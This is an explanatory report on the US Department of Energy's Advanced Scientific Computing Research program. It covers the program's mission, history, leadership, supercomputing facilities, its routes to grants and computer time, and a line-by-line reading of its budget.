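# The US Department of Energy's Advanced Scientific Computing Research program: mission, budget and evolution

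## What ASCR is and how it took its present form

Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) is a program of the US Department of Energy (DOE) that funds research in applied mathematics and computer science and runs supercomputers and a data network for scientists. It belongs to the Office of Science, the part of DOE that pays for basic research and runs ten of the department's 17 national laboratories. Congress gave ASCR $1,116 million for fiscal year 2026. Researchers from universities and companies may use its machines alongside DOE's own staff if their proposals pass review. DOE calls a machine or network run on these terms a user facility.

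The Office of Science has five other research programs, which cover materials and chemistry, biology and the environment, fusion, particle physics and nuclear physics. ASCR does much of its work for them. A fusion physicist who wants to simulate a plasma, or a seismologist who wants to simulate how earthquake waves travel through the ground under a city, relies on ASCR for the computer and often the algorithm.

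ASCR is headed by an associate director, who reports to Harriet Kung, the deputy director for science programs. The post above Kung's, director of the Office of Science, was vacant on the office's organization chart dated 9 August (DOE Office of Science, 2026). The Office of Science reports to Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, who also took charge of four other offices in a November 2025 restructuring, according to McKenzie (2025) in *FYI science policy briefs*.

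### The mission in 2004 and in fiscal 2027

In 2004 the DOE Office of Science described the program's mission on its web page *Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR)* as underpinning "DOE's world leadership in scientific computation". ASCR would do this by supporting research in applied mathematics, computer science and fast networks, and by providing the computers and networks that leading science requires. A later mission statement, still on ASCR's website, is "to discover, develop, and deploy computational and networking capabilities" that let scientists analyze, model, simulate and predict complex phenomena that matter to DOE.

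The program's fiscal 2027 budget request, the DOE Office of Science's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*, has a different tone. It opens with revolutions in artificial intelligence, quantum computing and high-performance computing, and with ASCR's part in hastening "a new age of scientific research". The request still covers large computers and networks, along with mathematics and computer science, which now include AI and quantum information science. ASCR also commits to building scientific applications with researchers in other fields and developing future hardware and software with US industry. The request describes ASCR as "core to the Genesis Mission", the DOE-led effort begun in November 2025 to speed up science with AI.

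ASCR's core mission has therefore lasted for more than 20 years, but AI and quantum computing, which the 2004 page did not mention, now receive the most emphasis. This change may partly reflect the texts' different purposes. The 2004 text introduced the program to the public, whereas officials wrote the 2027 text to persuade Congress to fund the program under an administration that ranks AI and quantum among its priorities. The older mission sentence, which stresses modeling and simulation, remains on the website.

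### Research and facilities

ASCR's budget has two halves of unequal size. Research receives about 30% of the fiscal 2026 money, and facilities receive the rest.

The research half has four activities. Applied mathematics produces algorithms and ways of estimating how far a simulation can be trusted. Computer science produces the software that lets scientists use very large machines. The computational partnerships activity is mostly SciDAC (Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing), which pairs mathematicians and computer scientists with scientists in other fields. Advanced computing technologies covers hardware not yet ready for a working supercomputer, such as quantum processors and chips that imitate neurons. Finkel (2026), in *Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR)*, counted about 400 active research projects in March 2026, including a few large centers and many small projects.

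The facilities half consists of three computing centers and a network:

- The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) in Tennessee runs Frontier, the first exascale computer, meaning one able to do at least a billion billion (10^18) calculations a second.
- The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) in Illinois runs Aurora, ASCR's second exascale machine. Both leadership facilities exist for calculations too large to run elsewhere.
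- The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, serves the widest group of Office of Science researchers, more than 11,000 people a year. Its main machine is Perlmutter.
- The Energy Sciences Network (ESnet), which Berkeley also manages, connects every DOE national laboratory and dozens of other DOE sites to more than 150 research networks around the world and to commercial cloud providers.

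ASCR quotes two kinds of speed for these machines. One is the theoretical limit of the hardware, and the other is the result on the benchmark behind the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's supercomputers. Finkel's slides give Frontier a theoretical limit of 2,027 petaflops and a benchmark result of 1.35 exaflops. (A petaflop is 10^15 calculations a second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops.) For Aurora the two figures are 1,980 petaflops and 1.01 exaflops, so its benchmark result exceeds the exascale threshold of one exaflop by about 1%.

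### From a mathematics program to exascale

The fullest history of the program is its own account, *ASCR@40* (2020), by the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC), which was ASCR's panel of outside advisers. The committee received the request to document ASCR's impacts in December 2017, and more than 100 scientists contributed, according to NERSC's web page about the project, also titled *ASCR@40*. Paul Messina, who co-chaired the work, had been the first director of the Exascale Computing Project, one of the history's main examples. The book is useful for dates and for the reasons officials gave at the time, but its claims tend to be generous. According to one passage, DOE centers dominated the TOP500 for 40 years, although the list began only in 1993.

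ASCAC traces ASCR to the early 1950s and John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer. He expected computers to be crucial to the technical problems of the Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's predecessor, and argued that researchers first had to understand the underlying mathematics. For example, the equations for a moving fluid describe a continuous substance, but a computer can only do arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, so researchers have to work out how to approximate the equations and how much error the approximation introduces. The commission set up a mathematics program at universities and its own laboratories, and after several reorganizations and name changes this program became ASCR. *Balancing Priorities in a Very Fast-Moving Field* (Susut, 2024) dates von Neumann's advocacy earlier, to the Manhattan Project.

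Adaptive mesh refinement is one result of this line of research. A simulation of combustion must cover interactions between atoms that last a billionth of a second and a visible flame that develops over a period a billion times longer. Using a grid fine enough for the atomic interactions everywhere would require far too much computation. Mathematicians at DOE laboratories and their colleagues developed a method that automatically changes the grid's resolution in space and time, so that the grid is fine only where the detail matters. Other results went into software libraries. SuperLU, a package for solving large systems of equations, came out in 1997, and according to ASCAC, users were downloading it more than 30,000 times a year in 2020. Boeing built it into software for virtual aircraft prototypes, and Disney built it into software for animation.

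Fusion scientists turned to simulation early because experiments on hot plasmas are slow and costly. In 1974 the government opened a computing center for them at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Researchers in other fields soon wanted the same service, and the center began admitting them in the 1980s. It later took the name NERSC and moved to Berkeley in 1996.

As the number of users grew, more of them worked far from the supercomputers. A supercomputer needs a special building and expert staff, but DOE's scientists worked all over the country. In 1986 DOE merged two small networks, one for fusion and one for high-energy physics, into ESnet. Those networks had run at the speed of a 56-kilobit modem. By 2020 ESnet carried hundreds of gigabits a second, millions of times as much.

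DOE also faced a shortage of people who could use the machines well. Many universities had no department of computational science in 1991, when DOE founded its Computational Science Graduate Fellowship. Fellows pursue a doctorate in mathematics, computer science, or a field of science or engineering, but must take courses in all three areas and work for a period at a DOE laboratory. DOE's computing research program adopted the name ASCR in 1999 and launched SciDAC in 2001.

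The leadership facilities date from the 2000s. NERSC divided its time among thousands of users, which suited most of them but left little room for a calculation that needed most of a very large machine. Few companies could afford a computer costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so Congress used the DOE High-End Computing Revitalization Act of 2004 to open ASCR's resources to US firms that could win time in a merit review. The insurer FM Global won time on Titan, then Oak Ridge's largest machine, to simulate a fire in a warehouse with goods stacked seven tiers and 35 feet high, which was beyond the company's own computers. Its engineers found that wooden pallets under the boxes slow the sideways spread of flames, and the company changed its advice to clients.

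By then electricity was the main obstacle to faster machines. The table lists successive Oak Ridge computers, with speeds and power from Susut's slides. The speeds are theoretical limits, and the last column is calculated by division.

| Machine | Year | Petaflops | Megawatts | Petaflops per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar | 2009 | 2.3 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Titan | 2012 | 27 | 9 | 3 |
| Summit | 2018 | 200 | 13 | 15 |
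| Frontier | 2022 | 2,000 | 29 | 69 |

At Jaguar's efficiency, a one-exaflop computer would have drawn about 2,600 megawatts, the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. Frontier is about 870 times as fast as Jaguar on less than five times the power. Much of the gain came from graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Oak Ridge adopted them with Titan. To use them, scientists had to rework programs they had written for ordinary processors, some of them over decades.

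The Exascale Computing Project existed largely to get that work done before the machines arrived. ASCR ran it jointly with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. The project began in 2016, lasted about seven years and cost the two sponsors about $1.8 billion. The money paid for applications, shared software and hardware research with manufacturers. DOE bought the computers separately. Susut's slides show applications in about 20 fields, including wind power, catalysis, cancer and the electricity grid.

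The computers came later than planned. In 2020 ASCAC expected exascale systems at both Oak Ridge and Argonne in 2021. According to DOE, Oak Ridge's Frontier took first place on the TOP500 in June 2022. Argonne's Aurora did not pass an exaflop on the benchmark until 2024. The project's software has remained useful since the project ended. A team from Livermore and two universities used code that grew out of one of the project's centers to build a warning system for tsunamis off the Pacific Northwest, where a wave can reach the coast minutes after an earthquake. The researchers do the heavy computing in advance, so when an earthquake strikes, the system can infer what happened on the sea floor, a problem with a billion unknowns, in 0.2 seconds. According to Finkel, existing methods would need years to match its accuracy. The work won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing.

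Susut, using a slide by Al Geist of Oak Ridge, concludes that exascale took "Incremental Steps in Innovation - not a Giant Leap". The table supports this, since each machine was four to eight times as efficient as the last. Susut also credits ASCR with lowering the risk of adopting GPUs for other agencies and for industry. This is harder to judge, because although Oak Ridge was an early and demanding customer, demand for GPUs from games and commercial AI was growing over the same years, and Susut heads the program.

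### Who runs ASCR now

Hal Finkel is ASCR's associate director, though many pages still name Ceren Susut, who took the post on 10 September 2023 (DOE Office of Science, *New Associate Director for Advanced Scientific Computing Research*, 2023). Finkel was listed as acting head on a chart dated 19 November 2025 (DOE Office of Science, 2025), and *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) still called him acting on 22 April 2026. An undated notice from Kung announced his permanent appointment and Susut's move to the deputy director's office. The appointment must have come between 22 April and 9 August, because the chart of 9 August doesn't mark him as acting. Finkel, a physicist, joined ASCR in 2020 after nearly a decade at Argonne's computing facility, where he led a team working on compilers and programming languages.

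ASCR's staff work in three divisions. One runs the facilities, and Computational Science Research and Partnerships shares the research half with Advanced Computing Technology. On the August chart, two people hold the program's four senior posts. Finkel is also acting head of the partnerships division, and Benjamin Brown, who heads facilities, is also acting head of the technology division.

The 2026 realignment of the Office of Science barely changed this structure. In March the office circulated a new chart that combined high energy physics and nuclear physics into one program and omitted several administrative offices, including the one for small-business grants. *DOE Reorganizes Office of Science* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that officials explained little of the plan publicly and said it would take some months to come into force. ASCR and its three divisions were intact in the version that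 Rameika (2026) presented to physicists on 22 May, in *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)*. The realignment was still incomplete in August, when the chart listed the two physics programs as separate offices, both led by Regina Rameika, and again included the small-business office, with its top post vacant.

The department-wide restructuring in late 2025 may matter more to ASCR, because it created an Office of AI and Quantum outside the Office of Science. One unnamed former senior manager in the Office of Science told the journalist Adrian Cho that the new offices might be a "performative" gesture towards the White House, but that "the marginalization of the Office of Science is real".

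### The advisory committee

ASCR no longer has its own advisory committee. DOE established the former one, the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC), on 12 August 1999 to give independent advice on long-range plans, priorities and the balance between parts of the program, according to the DOE Office of Science's *About ASCAC*. Its members came mainly from universities, national laboratories and industry. The committee reviewed five computing facilities in 2024 and the graduate fellowship in early 2025.

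In August 2025 DOE ended ASCAC and the five committees that advised the other research programs. President Trump had told agencies that February to review advisory committees that no law required. DOE replaced the six committees with a single Office of Science Advisory Committee, whose members Gil appoints. *DOE Consolidates Office of Science Advisory Committees* (McKenzie, 2025) reported Gil's argument that one body could handle research across disciplines more flexibly. A year later, *DOE Science Committee Draws Concerns Over Limited Expertise* (Zhang, 2026) reported scientists' concerns that the smaller committee might be unable to plan for the physical sciences. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reported that the committee was reverting its structure, so the arrangement may not last in its first form.

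The new committee's work already overlaps with ASCR's. DOE Office of Science's *Charges to the Office of Science Advisory Committee* lists four tasks due in 2027. One is on biology and another is on microelectronics. The third, due in March, is on open foundation models for science, which are large AI models that researchers can adapt to many uses. The fourth, due in September, matters most to people who use ASCR's machines because it covers peer review, the allocation of time, faster access and rights over data.

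A subcommittee has also drawn up a list of 16 large projects for the Office of Science to take on by 2036, the first such list since 2003. The subcommittee estimates that about $9 billion will be available for new projects over the decade, according to 许 (2026), *时隔23年，美国能源部科学办公室迎来新任务清单*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the magazine *Science*. Two of the four projects in the most urgent group are close to ASCR's existing plans. One is more computing infrastructure for AI, including a High Performance Data Facility at Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility in Virginia, and the other is a user facility for quantum computing. ASCR's fiscal 2027 request includes money for the data facility and for exploring the quantum one. The new list is not binding, but DOE followed the 2003 list closely. Of the 28 projects on that list, DOE has finished 11, is still building four and has cancelled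 only two, while the others turned into different projects.

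## How researchers get ASCR funding and computer time

ASCR awards money and computer time through separate competitions, so a mathematician with an ASCR grant still has to apply for hours on Frontier. Awards of computer time don't include money for staff, whom teams have to pay from another source.

### What the research money pays for

Applied Mathematics, which has $75 million in fiscal 2026, funds algorithms and software libraries such as the equation solver SuperLU. Computer Science has $85 million, and one of its older products is Argonne's MPICH, which lets thousands of processors working on one problem exchange data through a standard set of commands called MPI.

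Computational Partnerships ($51 million) is mostly SciDAC, which typically produces simulation codes for individual fields, such as fusion or nuclear fuel. Advanced Computing Technologies, the largest of the four at $121 million, supports quantum research centers, microelectronics, experimental machines for researchers to try, and the graduate fellowship. Researchers at one of the quantum centers made a 2-millimeter-long device for controlling the atoms in a quantum processor. It is 100 times as power-efficient as the best earlier devices, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Small, efficient controls matter because a useful quantum computer will have to manage very large numbers of atoms.

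### From solicitation to award

DOE invites proposals through solicitations that state the topic, the money available and who may apply. The Office of Science keeps a general solicitation open all year for ideas in any of its fields. The office expected to make about 500 awards from $500 million under the fiscal 2026 version, according to Grantable's copy of the notice, *FY 2026 Continuation of Solicitation for the Office of Science*.

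ASCR also runs narrower competitions. *DOE Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) Emerging Computing Technologies* (Pino, 2024) lists several from that year, on topics such as software for quantum computers and ways of shrinking scientific datasets without losing important features. One was open only to national laboratories, which had to compete for ASCR's whole base program of laboratory research. ASCR planned $87 million for four-year projects, and 15 of the 17 laboratories took part.

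Applicants normally start by asking the program manager named in the funding notice whether their idea fits. Some calls then require a letter of intent or a short pre-application. Outside experts read the full proposal and judge its scientific merit first, then the method, the team and its resources, and the budget. The program manager weighs their reviews against the program's priorities and recommends which proposals to fund. Selected applicants must still negotiate terms. In a flyer on its Genesis Mission awards in biology and environmental research, the DOE Office of Science warned that it could cancel negotiations for any reason.

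The timetable for applying can be short. In 2026, several DOE offices issued a joint Genesis Mission call for small and large awards. According to a notice from Kung, the small awards were $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and the large ones were $6 million to $15 million over three years. Teams seeking a large award had to send a letter of intent by 28 April and a full application three weeks later, by 19 May. Winners of small awards could apply for a large one by 17 December, according to NJIT's *The Genesis Mission*.

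### SciDAC

ASCR shares the cost of each SciDAC partnership with another DOE office, and both assign a program manager to it. The partner offices are the other Office of Science research programs and DOE's nuclear energy and electricity offices, according to a list SciDAC (2026) updated in July.

ASCR alone oversees the SciDAC institutes, which develop tools that many partnerships need. FASTMath works on numerical algorithms, RAPIDS on computer science and data, and LEADS, set up in 2025, on machine learning. FASTMath was working with 23 partnerships from the 2017 round, according to HPCwire's *Berkeley Lab Staff to Continue Leading SciDAC Institutes*. Some people work in both an institute and a partnership. Esmond Ng, FASTMath's deputy director in 2017, also helped lead a partnership that estimated how much melting ice sheets might raise sea level, Berkeley Lab reported. The biological and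 environmental research program was ASCR's partner in that project.

DOE reopens SciDAC to competition every few years, usually to prepare for a new generation of computers. The first round made 51 awards worth $57 million in fiscal 2001, according to SIAM News' *Applied Math/Computing Programs at DOE*. Its teams wrote codes for terascale machines, which do a trillion calculations a second. Later rounds began in 2006, 2011 and 2017, according to SciDAC. The 2017 round was for the generation just before exascale. Two SciDAC institutes, FASTMath and RAPIDS, then won $57.5 million for another five years. In December 2025 DOE announced $78.8 million for SciDAC institutes and $47.6 million for SciDAC work in basic energy sciences, according to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships.

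A recent project applied ASCR-funded mathematics to the design of stellarators, fusion devices that hold hot plasma in a twisted magnetic field. High-energy particles leak through gaps in the field, and the plasma loses the conditions that fusion needs. Researchers and the company Type One Energy used the mathematics to build a machine-learning model of the leaks. The DOE Office of Science reports that engineers can now design leak-proof fields ten times faster with no loss of accuracy. It credits the work to ASCR without naming SciDAC. Type One Energy later won 1.1 million node-hours on Frontier to simulate the plasma in a pilot plant. DOE also says the work speeds up the production of cheap fusion energy, but this claim is premature because a working plant needs more than a better design tool.

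### Algorithms compared with hardware

In its 2027 budget request, DOE claims that better mathematical methods have contributed "as much, if not more" to computational science as better hardware. It gives no figures, but the claim can be tested on a standard problem.

Suppose an engineer calculates the temperature throughout a block of metal by dividing it into a grid with n points along each side. This gives n³ equations with n³ unknown temperatures. If she solves them by elimination, the usual method in the early days of computing, the number of operations grows as n⁷. A later method, multigrid, corrects large-scale errors with little computation on coarse grids and small-scale errors on fine ones, so the number of operations grows only as n³. Multigrid is therefore faster by a factor of roughly n⁴, or about 17 million for a grid with 64 points along each side. Hardware that doubled in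 speed every 18 months would take 36 years to provide the same speedup.

DOE's claim is therefore reasonable for this type of problem, which is common in physics and engineering, but much less certain as a general rule. Few calculations have improved as much as this one. The stellarator method brought a tenfold gain, while Oak Ridge's machines became about 870 times as fast between 2009 and 2022. The contributions of algorithms and hardware are also hard to separate, because multigrid's advantage grows with the size of the grid, and a larger grid needs a larger computer.

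### Routes to computer time

ASCR's centers charge nothing for work that researchers intend to publish. A company that wants to keep its results secret generally pays the full cost. The centers allocate time in node-hours. A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer, and a node-hour is one hour's use of one node. Frontier has more than 9,400 nodes, so a team running on a fifth of the machine would use a million node-hours in about 22 days.

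Researchers get most ASCR computer time through three programs: INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), ALCC (the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge) and ERCAP, NERSC's annual process. The shares below come from the DOE Office of Science's *Accessing ASCR Facilities* and, for ALCC, from the office's latest *Call for Proposals*.

| Route | Frontier and Aurora | Perlmutter | Who decides |
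|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | None | Managers of the leadership facilities |
| ALCC | 10–30% | 10–30% | DOE program managers and ASCR leaders |
| ERCAP | None | About 80% | Office of Science program managers |
| Center reserves | About 10% | About 10% | The center |

### INCITE

INCITE is for the largest projects. Researchers anywhere in the world may apply, whatever the source of their funding. The call for 2027 ran from 8 April to 15 June 2026, with results due in November. INCITE expected to award between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours per machine, for one to three years.

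New applicants benefit from first getting a small allocation from a center's reserve, because they need test results from the machine. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* calls for measurements of how the team's own code performs as it uses more nodes, taken on a problem similar to the one the team plans to study. The main narrative can be up to 15 pages long, and a separate table must assign node-hours to each milestone.

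Panels of outside experts judge the science, and staff at the two facilities judge whether the team can use the machine well. The facilities' managers then choose the projects, giving most weight to potential impact. They set aside 10% of the computer time for people who earned their doctorates within the past ten years and have never led an INCITE project.

INCITE reviewers can turn down a good scientific idea because it doesn't need such a large machine. Applicants should normally plan to use at least about 20% of some major resource, such as processors or memory, though a large set of smaller related runs can qualify. Reviewers may also consider a request too small if it is less than a fifth of the average award. Test results from a different code weaken a proposal, and INCITE discourages applicants from bundling loosely related studies.

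For 2026, 75 of 143 proposals succeeded, including 14 in the early-career group (INCITE, 2025). Gaute Hagen of Oak Ridge received one of the larger awards, for work on the structure of atomic nuclei. Hagen's team got 1 million node-hours on Frontier, 1.2 million on Aurora and 200,000 on Polaris, a smaller Argonne machine (INCITE, 2026).

### ALCC

ALCC favors risky projects that serve DOE's mission, but it can support responses to national emergencies or bring in new users. Its year runs from July to June. For 2026–27 it offered 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora, plus smaller amounts on Polaris and Perlmutter. Applications were due by 26 January 2026, and DOE promised decisions by the end of May.

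Applicants must have approved funding for the whole project, but it doesn't have to come from DOE. They must also identify the DOE research area their work supports and name a program manager or sponsor. A proposal without input from the sponsoring program "will not be competitive", according to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ*. DOE managers, outside scientists and computing experts review the proposals, and a group of program managers and ASCR leaders chooses among them.

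DOE may reject a proposal without review if it is incomplete, has no recognized funding source, falls outside DOE's mission or exceeds the limit on hours. It may also do so if the team requests a GPU machine but doesn't plan to use the GPUs.

Projects that win computer time also have to use it steadily. Under the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that had used less than 10% of its hours by 1 November 2026 would lose a quarter of its unused hours. A team that had used only 80,000 of its million node-hours would lose 230,000. DOE planned a second check for 1 March 2027, and it can give the hours it takes back to other projects.

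### NERSC

Researchers with an Office of Science grant usually start at NERSC. They fill in an online form and choose the Office of Science program their work supports. Each program has its own pool of computing hours, which its managers allocate. Researchers without Office of Science funding may apply, but they have to show that a program is interested in their work, and funded projects have priority, according to NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*.

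For the 2026 allocation year, which began on 21 January, NERSC accepted requests from 11 August to 6 October 2025 and planned to announce decisions in mid-December. It also takes new requests at other times, but most of the hours have been allocated by then. The form shows an alert to applicants who request more than 10% of a program's pool. NERSC's *ERCAP 2026 Guidance* requires anyone requesting GPU time to explain why their code is ready for GPUs. Projects must renew every year. NERSC staff decide on small exploratory and educational projects.

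### Demand and supply

Researchers request far more computer time than ASCR has. Requests were about three times the available time for INCITE in 2025 and five times for ALCC in 2025–26, according to the DOE Office of Science. Of these two national competitions, ALCC is therefore more crowded, even though INCITE has the stricter technical standard. In 2025 ALCC awarded 38 million node-hours to 56 projects (DOE Office of Science, *Department of Energy Awards 38 Million Node-Hours of Computing Time*, 2025), an average of about 680,000 each. At NERSC, requests exceed capacity by a factor of three to ten each year.

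INCITE applicants requested 103.5 million node-hours for 2024, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*, and more than 141 million for 2026. Even so, the shortage may have eased. ALCC's latest call offered 37 million node-hours on the three machines that INCITE used in 2026. If that was 30% of the total, INCITE's 60% would be about 74 million, roughly half of what applicants requested for 2026.

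These ratios are an imperfect measure of need. Applicants who expect their requests to be cut have a reason to ask for too much, and some researchers don't apply because they expect to be rejected.

### The machines and their successors

Frontier uses AMD processors and Aurora uses Intel's, because DOE chose different designs for its two leadership facilities to spread its risk. Perlmutter, which combines AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs, has a theoretical limit of 125 petaflops, about a sixteenth of Frontier's. Each manufacturer has its own preferred way of programming GPUs, so users may have to do substantial work before a code written for one machine runs well on another.

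All three centers are preparing replacements. Oak Ridge's is called Discovery, and NERSC's, which Dell and Nvidia are supplying, is called Doudna. DOE expects both projects to enter their delivery phase in fiscal 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027. The 2027 request includes money for Argonne's replacement, still called ALCF-4 after its project, but no delivery date. The new machines must be installed and tested before normal use, and DOE plans to keep Frontier, Aurora and Perlmutter in full operation through fiscal 2027. Argonne's Early Science Program, described in ALCF's *Allocation Programs and Awards*, gives some teams access to a new machine before it opens to everyone.

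Researchers use ESnet, without applying for time, whenever they send data to or from a DOE laboratory. The current network, ESnet6, has a target of 99.9% uptime, which allows about nine hours of interruption a year. Its engineers also build tools for particular needs, such as a wireless link that fits in a pickup truck and sends seismic data from remote geothermal sites to DOE supercomputers, so researchers can analyze it as it arrives. They tested the link in Utah and Nevada. Planning for ESnet7 is due to begin in fiscal 2027.

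The High Performance Data Facility, still in development, will give researchers a place to store, manage and process large scientific datasets. ASCR requested $32 million for fiscal 2027 to seek DOE's approval for the facility's cost, schedule and construction, and may install it in stages.

### Funding per user

For a simple comparison of the facilities, the table shows each one's funding per user, based on fiscal 2025 figures from the DOE Office of Science.

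| Facility | Funding ($ million) | Users | Funding per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERSC | 146.8 | 11,719 | $12,500 |
| ALCF | 215.2 | 2,103 | $102,000 |
| OLCF | 260.0 | 1,738 | $150,000 |
| ESnet | 93.5 | 169 | $553,000 |

OLCF's funding per user is 12 times NERSC's, mainly because NERSC serves far more people and OLCF exists for very large calculations. Someone who runs a short test and someone who occupies much of Frontier for a week each count as one user.

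The funding also covers upgrade projects such as Discovery and Doudna, not just running the current machines, so a center can look expensive simply because it is buying a new computer. ESnet's figure is the least meaningful, because tens of thousands of scientists depend on the network but the official count is 169.

Cost per node-hour is more useful to someone judging an award. DOE plans to run Frontier's 9,400 nodes for 7,008 hours a year, or about 66 million node-hours. Dividing OLCF's $260 million in annual funding by that number gives about $4 per node-hour. An award of a million node-hours uses about $4 million of that funding, including its share of the upgrade.

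## How to read ASCR's budget

A published figure for ASCR's budget may be the president's request, a House or Senate proposal, or the amount enacted into law. These figures appear in different documents, and for the Office of Science as a whole they can differ by more than $1 billion.

### From request to law

The procedure is easiest to follow in fiscal 2026, which ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. It began in May 2025 with the president's request of $7,092 million for the Office of Science, 14% less than the year before.

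The appropriations committees of the House and Senate then wrote separate bills. DOE's money comes from the energy and water bill, which also funds dams and waterways. The House proposed $8.4 billion for the Office of Science, and a Senate draft proposed $8.25 billion, according to a table by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The firm didn't expect the Senate committee to vote on its draft but expected the two chambers to start negotiating.

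Congress had not passed a full-year funding law when fiscal year 2026 began. After a shutdown, it passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually keeps agencies funded at the previous year's level. Higher Ed Dive reported that the resolution ran until 30 January 2026. President Trump signed the full-year law on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year.

The appropriations act provides one sum for DOE's Science account, with no separate total for ASCR. An explanatory statement published with the act divides that sum among programs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2026), Congress sometimes gives the statement the force of law by referring to it in the act.

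| Stage | Document | Figures it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Request | DOE's budget justification | ASCR's total, each line within it, and DOE's reasons for changes |
| House and Senate bills | Bill text | The Science account |
| House and Senate bills | Committee report or explanatory statement | ASCR's total |
| Enacted law | Act | The Science account |
| Enacted law | Final explanatory statement | ASCR's total |
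| Continuing resolution | Stopgap law | Usually a rate based on last year's funding |

DOE's justification also gives the previous two years' enacted amounts, so it is the best single document for comparing years. But it comes out before Congress acts on the new request, so its last column is only a proposal.

Congress controls ASCR's budget less closely than the budgets of some other science programs. In the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, high energy physics has separate items for its two big construction projects, and Congress sets an amount for each, while ASCR has a single item covering everything from mathematics grants to new supercomputers. Congress can still set minimum amounts in its reports. For example, AIP reported that committees in both chambers recommended at least $245 million for quantum information science across the Office of Science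 for fiscal 2022.

For fiscal 2026, Congress provided $8,250 million for the Office of Science, $1,158 million (16%) more than the administration had requested. The final amount was within 2% of both chambers' earlier figures. A university or laboratory that planned on the request alone would have prepared for a deep cut that Congress did not make.

### Two totals for the same year

Even the enacted amount can differ between sources. DOE lists $8.25 billion for the Office of Science in 2026, but the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' summary of the final bill lists $8.4 billion. DOE counts only new money, and the difference appears to be $150 million that the law moved to science from unspent infrastructure funds.

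The choice affects later comparisons. The House bill for 2027 would provide $8,525 million, which is 3.3% more than the lower figure and 1.5% more than the higher one.

It also changes the size of the proposed cut to basic energy sciences, the materials and chemistry program. DOE's figures give a 15% cut for 2027. *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, from the House Science Committee, gives a 20% cut and starts from an amount exactly $150 million higher. Both documents give ASCR's 2026 total as $1,116.3 million, so ASCR's percentages don't have this problem.

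### ASCR's budget by line

The table below uses the DOE Office of Science's figures, in millions of dollars. The percentages are calculated from unrounded amounts.

| Line | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Mathematics | 68.2 | 75.4 | 58.8 | −22% |
| Computer Science | 76.7 | 85.4 | 50.8 | −41% |
| Computational Partnerships | 57.0 | 51.2 | 70.7 | +38% |
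| Advanced Computing Technologies | 105.1 | 120.6 | 142.2 | +18% |
| Energy Earthshot centers | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| **All research** | **310.0** | **332.6** | **322.6** | **−3%** |
| Production computing (mainly NERSC) | 154.5 | 170.3 | 183.0 | +7% |
| Leadership computing (OLCF and ALCF) | 475.2 | 513.0 | 490.0 | −4% |
| Network (ESnet) | 93.5 | 97.3 | 103.0 | +6% |
| Integrated Research Infrastructure | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.8 | +87% |
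| **All facilities** | **726.2** | **783.7** | **781.8** | **−0.2%** |
| **ASCR total** | **1,036.2** | **1,116.3** | **1,104.4** | **−1%** |

Facilities received 70% of ASCR's budget in 2025 and 2026 and would receive 71% in 2027. The two leadership facilities get more than all of ASCR's research. In 2026 they received $513 million, over three times as much as applied mathematics and computer science combined.

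The facilities lines also fund replacement machines, so a larger line doesn't necessarily give researchers more computer time that year. The last facilities line, Integrated Research Infrastructure, is for linking DOE's instruments, data and computers. Its 87% increase is only $2.7 million.

DOE writes that the 2027 request makes "modest reductions" to OLCF, ALCF and NERSC, but the production computing line, which funds NERSC, rises by $12.7 million. The likely explanation is that the line also pays for the High Performance Data Facility, for which DOE wants more money in 2027, so NERSC's own funding could fall even as the line grows. In fiscal 2025 the line was already $7.7 million larger than NERSC's funding.

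Congress increased ASCR's budget by $80.1 million, or 7.7%, in 2026, while the Office of Science as a whole gained only $10 million. About $57 million of ASCR's increase went to facilities. Funding for applied mathematics and computer science also grew, by a combined 11%, which makes the cuts proposed for the following year look steeper.

### The longer trend

ASCR's annual budget has grown by 73% since fiscal 2017, when it was $647 million, according to AIP. Inflation accounts for much of that growth. The table uses an assumed price increase of about 30% between fiscal 2017 and 2026, including about 3% in fiscal 2026.

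| Fiscal year | Enacted ($ million) | In 2026 prices ($ million) | Exascale and other large purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 647 | About 840 | Exascale Computing Project in its early years |
| 2025 | 1,036 | About 1,070 | Project over, replacement supercomputers in preparation |
| 2026 | 1,116 | 1,116 | Replacement supercomputers in preparation |

ASCR's budget has grown by about a third in nine years, after inflation. The 2017 figure is an imperfect baseline because the Exascale Computing Project had begun the year before. ASCR and the National Nuclear Security Administration together spent an average of about $260 million a year on the project, and ASCR's budget did not return to its earlier level after the project ended.

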